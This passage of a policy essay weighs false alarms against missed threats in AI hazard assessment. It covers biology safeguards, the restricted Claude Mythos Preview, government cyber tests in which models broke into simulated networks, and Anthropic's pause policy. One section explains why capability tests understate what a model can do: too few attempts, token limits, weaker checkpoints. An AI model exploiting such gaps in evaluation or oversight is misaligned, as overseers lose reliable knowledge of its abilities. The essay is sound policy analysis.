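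Whether the 2025 precautions were false alarms depends partly on what "significantly assist" means, which the definition doesn't quantify. Most people would probably not count a 1.4-fold effect on individual tasks as significant assistance, and the trial makes a fivefold effect look very unlikely. Forecasters surveyed in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* thought that if a future trial found a fivefold effect, the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would double. On this evidence, Opus 4 was probably below the threshold. But neither company could have known this when it decided, because the trial ended in August 2025 and Hong and colleagues published it in February 2026. They also warned against treating the result as a worst-case estimate.

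### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic went much further in 2026 by keeping a model off general sale. The model, Claude Mythos Preview, was announced on 7 April and was very good at breaking into computer systems. According to IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, only a few major technology companies received access, through Project Glasswing, a programme meant to let them repair their software first. The policy that led to the biology safeguards offered little guidance for this decision, since Anthropic had described it in 2025 as focusing on weapons of mass destruction.

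This time there was direct evidence that the model, Claude Mythos Preview, could carry out cyberattacks, but it was unclear how much damage it could do outside a test. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". Taking it over requires 32 steps, which the institute thinks would take a person about 20 hours. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. But the network had no defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off security alerts, so the institute said it could not be sure that the model could attack a well-defended system.

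Sceptics suspected that Anthropic's announcement about Mythos was marketing. Marcus, in *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, quoted one who thought it "smells overhyped" and complained that outsiders could not evaluate the model for themselves. Restricting a model does make the developer's claims harder to check, as the critics of GPT-2 had also found.

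*Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), a review by the independent research group Epoch AI, separated two skills an attacker needs, finding a flaw in software and writing a program to exploit it. Using about fifteen tests, mostly of the second skill, Epoch AI estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the existing trend, with a range of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead of the trend.

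The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. Among 21 large organisations, the number of serious flaws on record was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. The rise may not reflect a sudden jump in ability, because Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million worth of use of Mythos Preview, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. When the maintainers of curl, a heavily checked piece of software, used the model, it reported one real but minor flaw and four false ones. Epoch AI concluded that the model might be as good at finding flaws as an elite human researcher, but that earlier models had already been very good.

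So the sceptics were wrong about writing attacks and may have been partly right about finding flaws. They could also point out that GPT-5.5 was available to the public without causing a catastrophe. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the institute had found that GPT-5.5 too could complete one of its simulated attacks. But Epoch AI considered Mythos Preview much better than GPT-5.5 at exploiting flaws, so the absence of a catastrophe after GPT-5.5's release is weak evidence about what releasing Mythos would have done.

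The restriction burdened customers more than the biology safeguards had, because most could not use the model at all, including many who would have used it for defence. Palo Alto Networks, a security company in the programme, said that the newest models had done a year's worth of security testing in under three weeks. A hospital or small firm outside the programme could not use Mythos Preview for such testing, though it benefited indirectly whenever a large supplier repaired software that it also used.

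The benefit of restricting Mythos was extra time. If the seven-month estimate is right and the trend continued, other developers would have reached the same level by about November even if Anthropic had never released the model. *M* was therefore the harm that attackers would have done with Mythos during those months, minus the harm they did anyway with other models.

### The attacks of autumn 2026

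Fortune (2026) reported on 1 September that OpenAI would limit the release of GPT-6 Astra over hacking concerns, less than five months after Anthropic restricted a model for the same reason. In one test, GPT-6 Astra had found two previously unknown flaws and used them in an attack, so OpenAI had much firmer evidence of hacking risk than it had had of biological risk from ChatGPT Agent.

The AI Security Institute had meanwhile built a harder simulated network, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no way in left on purpose. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AI Security Institute, 2026), published on 1 December, reports that both models broke into the network in every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, never did. Shanklin (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, reports that the institute had expected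 the test to last "for a lot longer".

The models had their safeguards switched off, so the result does not show what a member of the public could do with them. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that no security team was watching and that a mistake in the setup gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. The model's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing. Only eight months earlier, the institute could not say whether any model could break into better-protected networks. The result shows that fears of such break-ins were sound, but it cannot show that Anthropic was right about Mythos, which is a different model.

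On 24 November Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the attackers mostly combined freely available hacking tools with cheap models that anyone can download, or with illegally resold access to other models. They worked faster and more persistently than before, but they exploited familiar weaknesses, and the centre thought ordinary good security would have prevented nearly everything it had seen.

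These attacks are poor evidence for either side of the argument about Mythos. The attackers did not need an exceptional model, so restricting one could not have stopped them, which suggests a smaller *M*. But they did damage with weaker models, and it is reasonable to think they would have done more with a stronger one, especially against organisations that had taken ordinary precautions. Nobody can observe how many attacks would have happened if Anthropic had released Mythos in April.

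The timing of the British warnings also shows that an early lack of harm proves little. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reported on 3 November that developers were finding and repairing far more flaws than before, but that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks that used them. Three weeks later the NCSC reported that AI-assisted attacks had been rising since September. The two reports may describe different things, since the attacks in the NCSC report did not depend on newly discovered flaws. But anyone who took the first report as proof that AI was not helping attackers would have been wrong.

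### Why a failed test proves little

One successful break-in is enough to show that a model can break into a particular test network. A model that fails may lack the ability, or the testers may have given it too few attempts, too little computing power, poor instructions or the wrong tools.

An early test result understated what Mythos Preview could do in the version that companies were already using. In April the AI Security Institute reported that the model could not complete a second simulated attack, "Cooling Tower", which involved industrial equipment. The institute warned that this did not necessarily mean the model was bad at attacking such equipment, since it had got stuck on the ordinary office computers that came first. By June, according to Epoch AI, the institute had reported that the version Anthropic had given to its partners completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts. Epoch AI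 explains that some early tests had used a checkpoint, a copy of the model saved before its development was complete, and that this copy was clearly weaker.

Even with the right version, a few failures leave a lot of room for doubt. If a model succeeds in a fraction *s* of its attempts, and the attempts are independent, the chance that it fails *n* times in a row is

$$(1-s)^n$$

Setting this chance at 5% gives the highest success rate that a run of failures leaves reasonably plausible:

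| Failures in a row | Highest plausible success rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

A model that succeeds at a task 5% of the time has a 60% chance of failing ten attempts in a row. An attacker who makes 100 attempts will almost certainly succeed at least once. A short test can therefore clear a model that a patient attacker could use to do harm, particularly if attempts are cheap and nobody notices the failures.

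More computing power can also change the result. The institute limited each run in April to 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached that limit, and the institute expected it to do better with more tokens. A test with a fixed budget measures what the model can do for that money, but a state or a criminal gang may be willing to spend more.

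In tests that involve people, the participants may also not use the model well. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the participants with AI models never showed the models a picture of their work, although a picture could have helped with some problems. Participants who used the models more did not do better at growing cells, which suggests that practice alone would not have been enough. But a small group chosen for its skill might have got much more out of the same models.

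A model's success on a test is also limited evidence, because it shows only what the model can do under the test's conditions. o3 did better than most virologists on written questions, but novices with access to it were no more likely to finish the laboratory work than those without it. A test can therefore overstate a danger if its tasks are easier than the real work.

Developers can rule out an ability when a model is far from having it, because a model that cannot do the easy early steps of a task, even with good tools and many attempts, almost certainly cannot do the whole task. Anthropic could clear Sonnet 3.7 because it was far below the threshold. The company found that determining a model's status takes longer as the model gets closer to the threshold, because the model can do most of the steps and testers have to find out whether the remaining ones would stop it. A rule that requires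 stronger safeguards until the developer is sure will therefore produce most of its false alarms among models that are nearly dangerous.

Comparing a new model with one that is already available is easier than proving it safe, but it still requires good evidence. The *Beam Model Technical Report*, published by the developer Reflection in November 2026, describes a trial in which novices planned the reconstruction of a dangerous virus on paper, with help from either Reflection's new model, Beam, or an existing one, Kimi K3. Those using Beam scored lower, but the trial was small, the difference was not statistically significant and nobody did any laboratory work, so Beam could still be the more helpful of the two. Even if it is not, Kimi K3 may already be too helpful, which the comparison cannot show.

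## Should AI hazard assessors weight the two errors the same way?

American analysts in the 1950s thought that underestimating Soviet forces could lose a war, while overestimating them would only waste money. Similar reasoning helped to justify the invasion of Iraq, where a false alarm led to disaster. Applied to AI, the argument is that a dangerous model could kill many people, while an unnecessary safeguard mostly annoys customers. Whether this argument is sound depends on how harmful a missed threat would be compared with a false alarm, which varies with the response. Many differences between weapons and AI models do not affect that comparison. For example, AI tests often fail to reveal what a model can do, which makes the probability of a threat harder to estimate but does not change the harm either error would do.

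### What makes a miss worse

Most responses to a suspect AI model do far less harm than a war. The war in Iraq caused at least 300,000 violent deaths, whereas the safeguards that Anthropic applied to Claude Opus 4 in 2025 blocked some legitimate questions about biology. Nine months later, Anthropic (2026) said it had applied them "at reasonable costs to the operation of the company". The company's assessment of its own safeguards leaves out the researchers whose questions were blocked, but no reasonable estimate of the harm to them would bring *F* close to the harm of a war.

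A company can also withdraw a safeguard, whereas a government that discovers its mistake after an invasion cannot undo the deaths. If Anthropic learns that a model was harmless, it can switch off the filters, so *F* is only the harm the filters did until then.

Some AI misses, by contrast, are permanent. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, anyone can keep a copy. But a company that runs the model on its own computers can restrict it after the first signs of misuse, so *M* covers only the harm done before the company acts. Suppose a safeguard has an *F* of 1, and *M* is 27 if the model is downloadable but only 4 if the company can stop the misuse quickly. The threshold is under 4% for the downloadable model and 20% for the other. The difference is probably larger for hacking than for biology, where the first sign of misuse might be an outbreak.

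### What makes a false alarm worse

A restriction may harm people who never hear about it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, believes that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he recalls that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If he is right about the benefits, stopping AI development without good reason could lead to a great many deaths. That is a strong argument against a long halt, but a weak one against a filter on questions about dangerous viruses, because nearly all medical research could continue unaffected.

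Restrictions can also concentrate power. When Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to a few large companies, it decided who could use the best tool for finding flaws in software. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to leaving such decisions to a company that is winning the commercial race. Concentration also creates a technical risk. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, warn that so many services already depend on a few models that one fault could spread through all of them. Rules that only the largest developers can afford to follow would increase this dependence.

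After the invasion of Iraq, the terrorism expert Jessica Stern and the law professor Jonathan Wiener compared President Bush's 2002 national security strategy with the precautionary principle in environmental policy (*Precaution Against Terrorism*, 2006). Both allow a government to act before it has proof, and strong versions of both require the suspect to prove that there is no danger. They noticed that the political left tended to support precaution over pollution and oppose it over terrorism, while the right did the reverse. They thought both sides should look at the consequences of each measure instead.

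Their main objection is that any action against one risk can create others. They therefore think a government should assess what they call the full portfolio, which includes both the risks a measure would increase and those it would reduce. An AI restriction, for example, might increase risk by preventing hospitals from testing their own software or by driving customers to a less careful developer.

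Some of these harms occur whether or not the model is dangerous, so they increase *F* and reduce *M*. Suppose a restriction has an *F* of 1 and an *M* of 27, and an assessor then notices a side effect that does 3 units of harm in either case. *F* becomes 4, *M* becomes 24, and the threshold rises from under 4% to 14%.

Stern and Wiener, who do not reject precaution, measure it by how early and how severely a government acts, and a government can choose one without the other. The strategy of 2002 led to early and extremely severe action. An AI developer can act just as early with a mild measure, keeping the side effects small while it looks for better evidence.

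### The evidence dilemma

Looking for better evidence takes time, and AI models change quickly. Bengio and colleagues call the resulting problem the "evidence dilemma". Policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm.

Waiting for a study makes sense only if its results will arrive in time, and the results of AI studies often come too late. Anthropic supported a laboratory trial of whether its models could help people make biological weapons, but complained that more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

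The dilemma is much less severe for responses that are quick to adopt and reverse. A company can add a filter within weeks and remove it just as quickly, so it has little reason to wait for proof. Major legislation usually takes years to pass, according to Bengio and colleagues, and a bad law can be equally slow to repeal. That gives legislators a reason to demand better evidence, but if they start drafting only when the evidence is complete, the law will arrive years after the danger. They can reduce this delay by writing the law early and making its strictest parts depend on later findings.

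Governments can also require developers to disclose more. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a statement of points on which AI researchers agree, recommends reporting rules that would generate evidence about shared risks, as inspections do for weapons. Such rules impose little burden if the models are harmless.

### If AI is a normal technology

Some critics think assessors have badly overestimated *M*. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will change society over decades, as electricity did. Organisations take a long time to reorganise their work around a new technology, and they move most slowly where mistakes are dangerous. People would therefore have time to notice harms and respond.

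Narayanan and Kapoor also rate *F* as high. They think keeping powerful models in a few hands would concentrate power and leave society dependent on a few points of failure. Drastic measures meant to control a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, could make matters much worse if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology. They prefer resilience, which means strengthening potential targets so that they can withstand attacks made with any model.

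Scott Alexander, writing for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argues in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) that people are adopting AI much faster than this account suggests. Bengio and colleagues report that people have taken up AI faster than they took up the personal computer, and that at least 700 million use the leading systems every week. But many of them may use a chatbot only now and then, which is very different from a hospital reorganising its work around one.

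A more serious reply is that a developer can put a new model to work on designing the next one as soon as training ends, without waiting for customers or regulators. If this sharply accelerates progress, there could be little time to respond. Slow adoption by hospitals and banks does not restrain criminals either, and attackers were already using AI widely in the autumn of 2026.

Those attacks also support the case for resilience, since Britain's cyber security centre thought ordinary good security would have stopped nearly all of them. Better security reduces the harm any model can do, which lowers *M* for every model and makes it less urgent to restrict a particular one. It is also worth having if AI turns out to be more dangerous than Narayanan and Kapoor expect.

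People who disagree about how much harm a missed threat would do (*M*) can often agree on responses that would do little harm if the alarm were false (a low *F*). Later in 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote the article *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* with members of the AI Futures Project. Both sides supported transparency, auditing and strengthening the government's ability to track what the industry is doing.

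### Twenty models a year

Suppose developers release 20 models a year, of which 2 are hazardous. A test flags 90% of the hazardous models and 30% of the harmless ones. On average it raises 1.8 true alarms a year and 5.4 false ones, so three in four alarms are false.

A critic could fairly call this a poor record, because the test judges only 72% of the models correctly, while someone who called every model harmless would be right 90% of the time. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch et al., 2026) points out that accuracy treats both kinds of error as equally important, which is a judgment about their consequences that many readers will not notice.

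If a missed hazard costs 27 and an unnecessary safeguard costs 1, the test looks much better. Applying safeguards to every flagged model costs 10.8 a year, half from false alarms and half from occasional misses. Applying none costs 54, and applying them to all 20 models costs 18. Safeguards are worth applying when the chance that a model is hazardous exceeds 1/28, or just under 4%. A flagged model has a 25% chance, well above that threshold, so it should get safeguards even though most alarms are false.

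Now suppose each false alarm also makes people less likely to believe the next warning, and that this loss of trust raises *F* from 1 to 3. The threshold rises to 3/30, or 10%. The developer should still apply safeguards to a flagged model, and would have reason to stop only if *F* were above 9. But it should no longer apply them to a model with a 6% chance of being hazardous, which was above the earlier threshold.

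The loss of trust can also change where the assessor should set the test's cut-off. With the same skill, a stricter cut-off would catch 70% of the hazardous models and flag only 10% of the harmless ones:

| Each year | Lenient cut-off | Strict cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| True alarms | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| False alarms | 5.4 | 1.8 |
| Misses | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Total cost if *F* is 1 | 10.8 | 18.0 |
| Total cost if *F* is 3 | 21.6 | 21.6 |

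The lenient cut-off is clearly better when false alarms cost 1, but its advantage disappears when they cost 3.

The figure of 2 for lost trust is a guess. Research on tornado warnings is mixed on whether false alarms make people ignore true ones, and nobody has measured the effect for AI. The loss probably depends on how public the alarm is. A company risks hardly any trust by quietly adding a filter, but a good deal by announcing that its model is too dangerous to sell, as OpenAI found with GPT-2. Amodei acknowledges that people already accuse Anthropic of hype and "doomerism" when it warns about AI.

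Even a correct alarm can reduce trust if the safeguards work. In the example, the public would hear about seven alarms a year and see hardly any disasters, so many people would conclude that the assessors were exaggerating.

### What developers gain and lose by an alarm

Most of the harm from a miss would fall on other people, so a developer that considered only its own interests would set the threshold for acting much too high. Suppose a safeguard costs the company 1 unit and a miss does 27 units of harm to society, a ninth of it to the company. The company would then set *M* at 3 and act only if the probability of a threat were above 25%, when the right threshold is under 4%.

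A company can also gain by raising an alarm, because when it warns that its model is dangerously capable, customers learn that the model is very capable. Investors do not always punish caution. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced a delay in training its next model and proposed new laws for the whole industry. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*. One morning's trading is weak evidence, and investors may have cared more about the proposed laws than the delay.

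Karpf argues in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Amodei's moral concerns and his self-interest cannot be aligned. He points out that Amodei was very worried about AI, but not worried enough to delay Anthropic's public share offering. The offering does not prove that Amodei was exaggerating, since a sincere person could have wanted the money for safety research, but it is a good reason not to rely on his judgment alone.

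These incentives can bias a developer's estimate in opposite directions, so outsiders cannot correct it by always raising or always lowering it. They need someone with no stake in the answer to check it. Government institutes are better placed to do this because they have no product to sell, though they too may fear blame for a miss more than for a false alarm.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

A promise made in advance can protect a decision from these incentives if the company keeps it. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research group GovAI, the first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023 committed the company to pause developing and deploying models if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level of danger.

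Anthropic dropped that general commitment on 24 February 2026. It said its tests had left it in a "zone of ambiguity", where it could no longer argue strongly that biological risk was low but could not show that it was high. Governments had also done less than it had hoped, and it thought one company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements alone.

Anthropic's main argument, in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), was that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. If that is right, *M* is smaller, just as Israel's readiness to bomb the Syrian reactor reduced the value of an American strike. Suppose a dangerous model would cause a loss of 27, a needless pause would cause a loss of 3, and there is an 80% chance that a rival would soon cause the same harm anyway. Pausing a dangerous model would then prevent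 an average loss of only 5.4, and the threshold for pausing would rise from 10% to 36%.

The new policy kept a promise to delay in two situations that fit this reasoning. In the first, Anthropic has or is about to have a highly capable model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it. In the second, there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can show that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. In both situations, delaying would be less likely to give a careless rival the lead. But Anthropic has to judge whether either situation applies, and it concedes that it will often lack the information to be sure.

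The argument about competitors has a serious flaw if every developer accepts it. Each can correctly calculate that its own pause would prevent little harm, so all of them continue, although they could have prevented the whole loss by pausing together. Anthropic recognises this and says that outside bodies should probably decide whether each developer's case for safety is good enough.

The old promise could also have distorted the company's assessments. If finding a model dangerous would force Anthropic to stop work, everyone involved had a strong reason to find it safe. Removing the promise makes it easier to be honest about the risk but also makes an honest warning less likely to lead to a pause. The public will find it hard to judge whether this was a good trade-off, partly because Anthropic keeps changing the policy, with four more revisions by July 2026.

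### The six-week delay

Nine months after dropping its promise, Anthropic delayed a model anyway, putting off pretraining, the first main stage of building it, by at least six weeks. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported the decision on 30 November. In a passage reprinted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), Amodei says the delay was mainly meant to improve the security of the model's weights and the quality of its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as intended. No incident had prompted it.

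Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project reports in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that in the group's model, the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The effect is small largely because Anthropic's other research continues.

Anthropic also promised not to use a new frontier model for research on improving later models during the first 14 days after training. Amodei proposed that the law should require 60 to 90 days. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate the effect on the arrival of superintelligence (ASI), while Lifland looked at earlier milestones:

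| Milestone | Delay from a 14-day wait | Delay from a longer wait |
|---|---|---|
| AI fully automates AI research | About 2 weeks | About 2 months (60–90 days) |
| AI can do nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | About 3.5–5 months (60–90 days) |
| Superintelligence | 37 days | 126 days (60 days) |

These estimates are very uncertain and assume that the waits apply to every new AI model. They also come from the same model of AI progress, so their rough agreement is not independent confirmation.

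A gain of two or three days is small, but it measures only how much later dangerous models would arrive. Anthropic said it wanted to protect its next model better before training it. Six weeks of work that made the weights much harder to steal could justify the delay, even if the model is just as capable when it appears. Nobody outside the company can yet tell how much its security improved.

The small gain in time also suggests that *F* was small, because a delay that hardly postpones dangerous capabilities probably hardly postpones new medicines either. Amodei says the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so Anthropic itself bears most of the cost.

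Others wanted the company to go much further. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where slowing down a little is not enough. Lifland wants an immediate pause in AI research to gain time for an agreement with China. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and the world would lose great benefits. All three fear missing a threat, but they disagree about whether a pause would prevent that and how much harm a pause would do.

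### How assessors could do better

The costs of a filter, a limit on access and a halt to development are so different that no single weighting of the two errors can suit all of them. A developer or regulator could instead set a separate threshold for each response before testing a model. The figures below are only illustrations, and *M* varies because each response would prevent a different amount of harm:

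| Response | *F* | *M* | Act above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter dangerous questions | 1 | 27 | 4% |
| Sell only to approved customers | 10 | 40 | 20% |
| Halt development | 60 | 40 | 60% |

An assessor considering a filter should give a missed threat far more weight than a false alarm. For a long halt across the industry, the two errors may be much closer in harm, and a false alarm could even be worse. The harm from a halt depends mainly on how useful AI would have been and whether rival states would stop too.

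Thresholds of this kind might also have helped Anthropic with its zone of ambiguity. Its policy depended on whether a model had reached a certain level of ability, which its tests could not settle. If the policy had set a probability threshold for each response, the company could have acted on an estimate of 15% by filtering questions and continuing to sell the model. It would still have had to defend that estimate, but without claiming more certainty than it had.

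Setting thresholds in advance makes it harder to change the standard once a profitable model is ready. But a threshold is useful only if someone will act on it, as the fate of Anthropic's pause commitment suggests. Thresholds can also become outdated. Bengio and colleagues note that some rules apply to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power, although developers can now improve a model by giving it more computing power when it answers questions. Each threshold should therefore have a review date, so that nobody has to rewrite it during a dispute about a particular model.

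Assessors should also report the probability separately from any recommendation. This was Jeffrey's answer to Rudner, and it prevents a fear of misses from affecting both the estimate and the threshold. Anthropic's policy partly separates the two, because its Risk Reports must assess each threat and then explain separately whether the benefits justify the risks. But the reports need not include numerical probabilities, and the chief executive and another company official approve both the assessment and the resulting decision.

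It would be better if different people estimated the probabilities and set the thresholds. Stern and Wiener wanted a White House office to review counterterrorism measures the way officials already reviewed the costs and benefits of environmental rules. A similar body could set thresholds for AI, with independent testers supplying the probabilities. It would also need the power to enforce its decisions. Karpf makes this point about Amodei's comparison of AI monitors with bank regulators, who are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties.

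Finally, assessors should publish a record of their past judgments. Anthropic already promises to review some earlier decisions and report missed safety goals, but its annual outside review checks whether it followed its procedures, not whether its judgments were right. A useful record would list every model the company cleared or restricted, with the probability it gave at the time.

Those judgments are hard to score because safeguards may prevent the harm that would have proved a warning correct. Assessors can avoid part of this problem by scoring their claims about a model's abilities instead of waiting for an attack. They could retest old models, including those they cleared, with better tools to see which abilities they had missed or exaggerated.

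One company's record would still be too short to give a precise estimate of how often its assessors miss a hazardous model. In the example of 20 models a year, five years of testing would include only 10 hazardous ones. If the assessors caught nine of them, their true hit rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 56% to nearly 100%. Developers and government institutes would have to pool their results to get a precise estimate much sooner.
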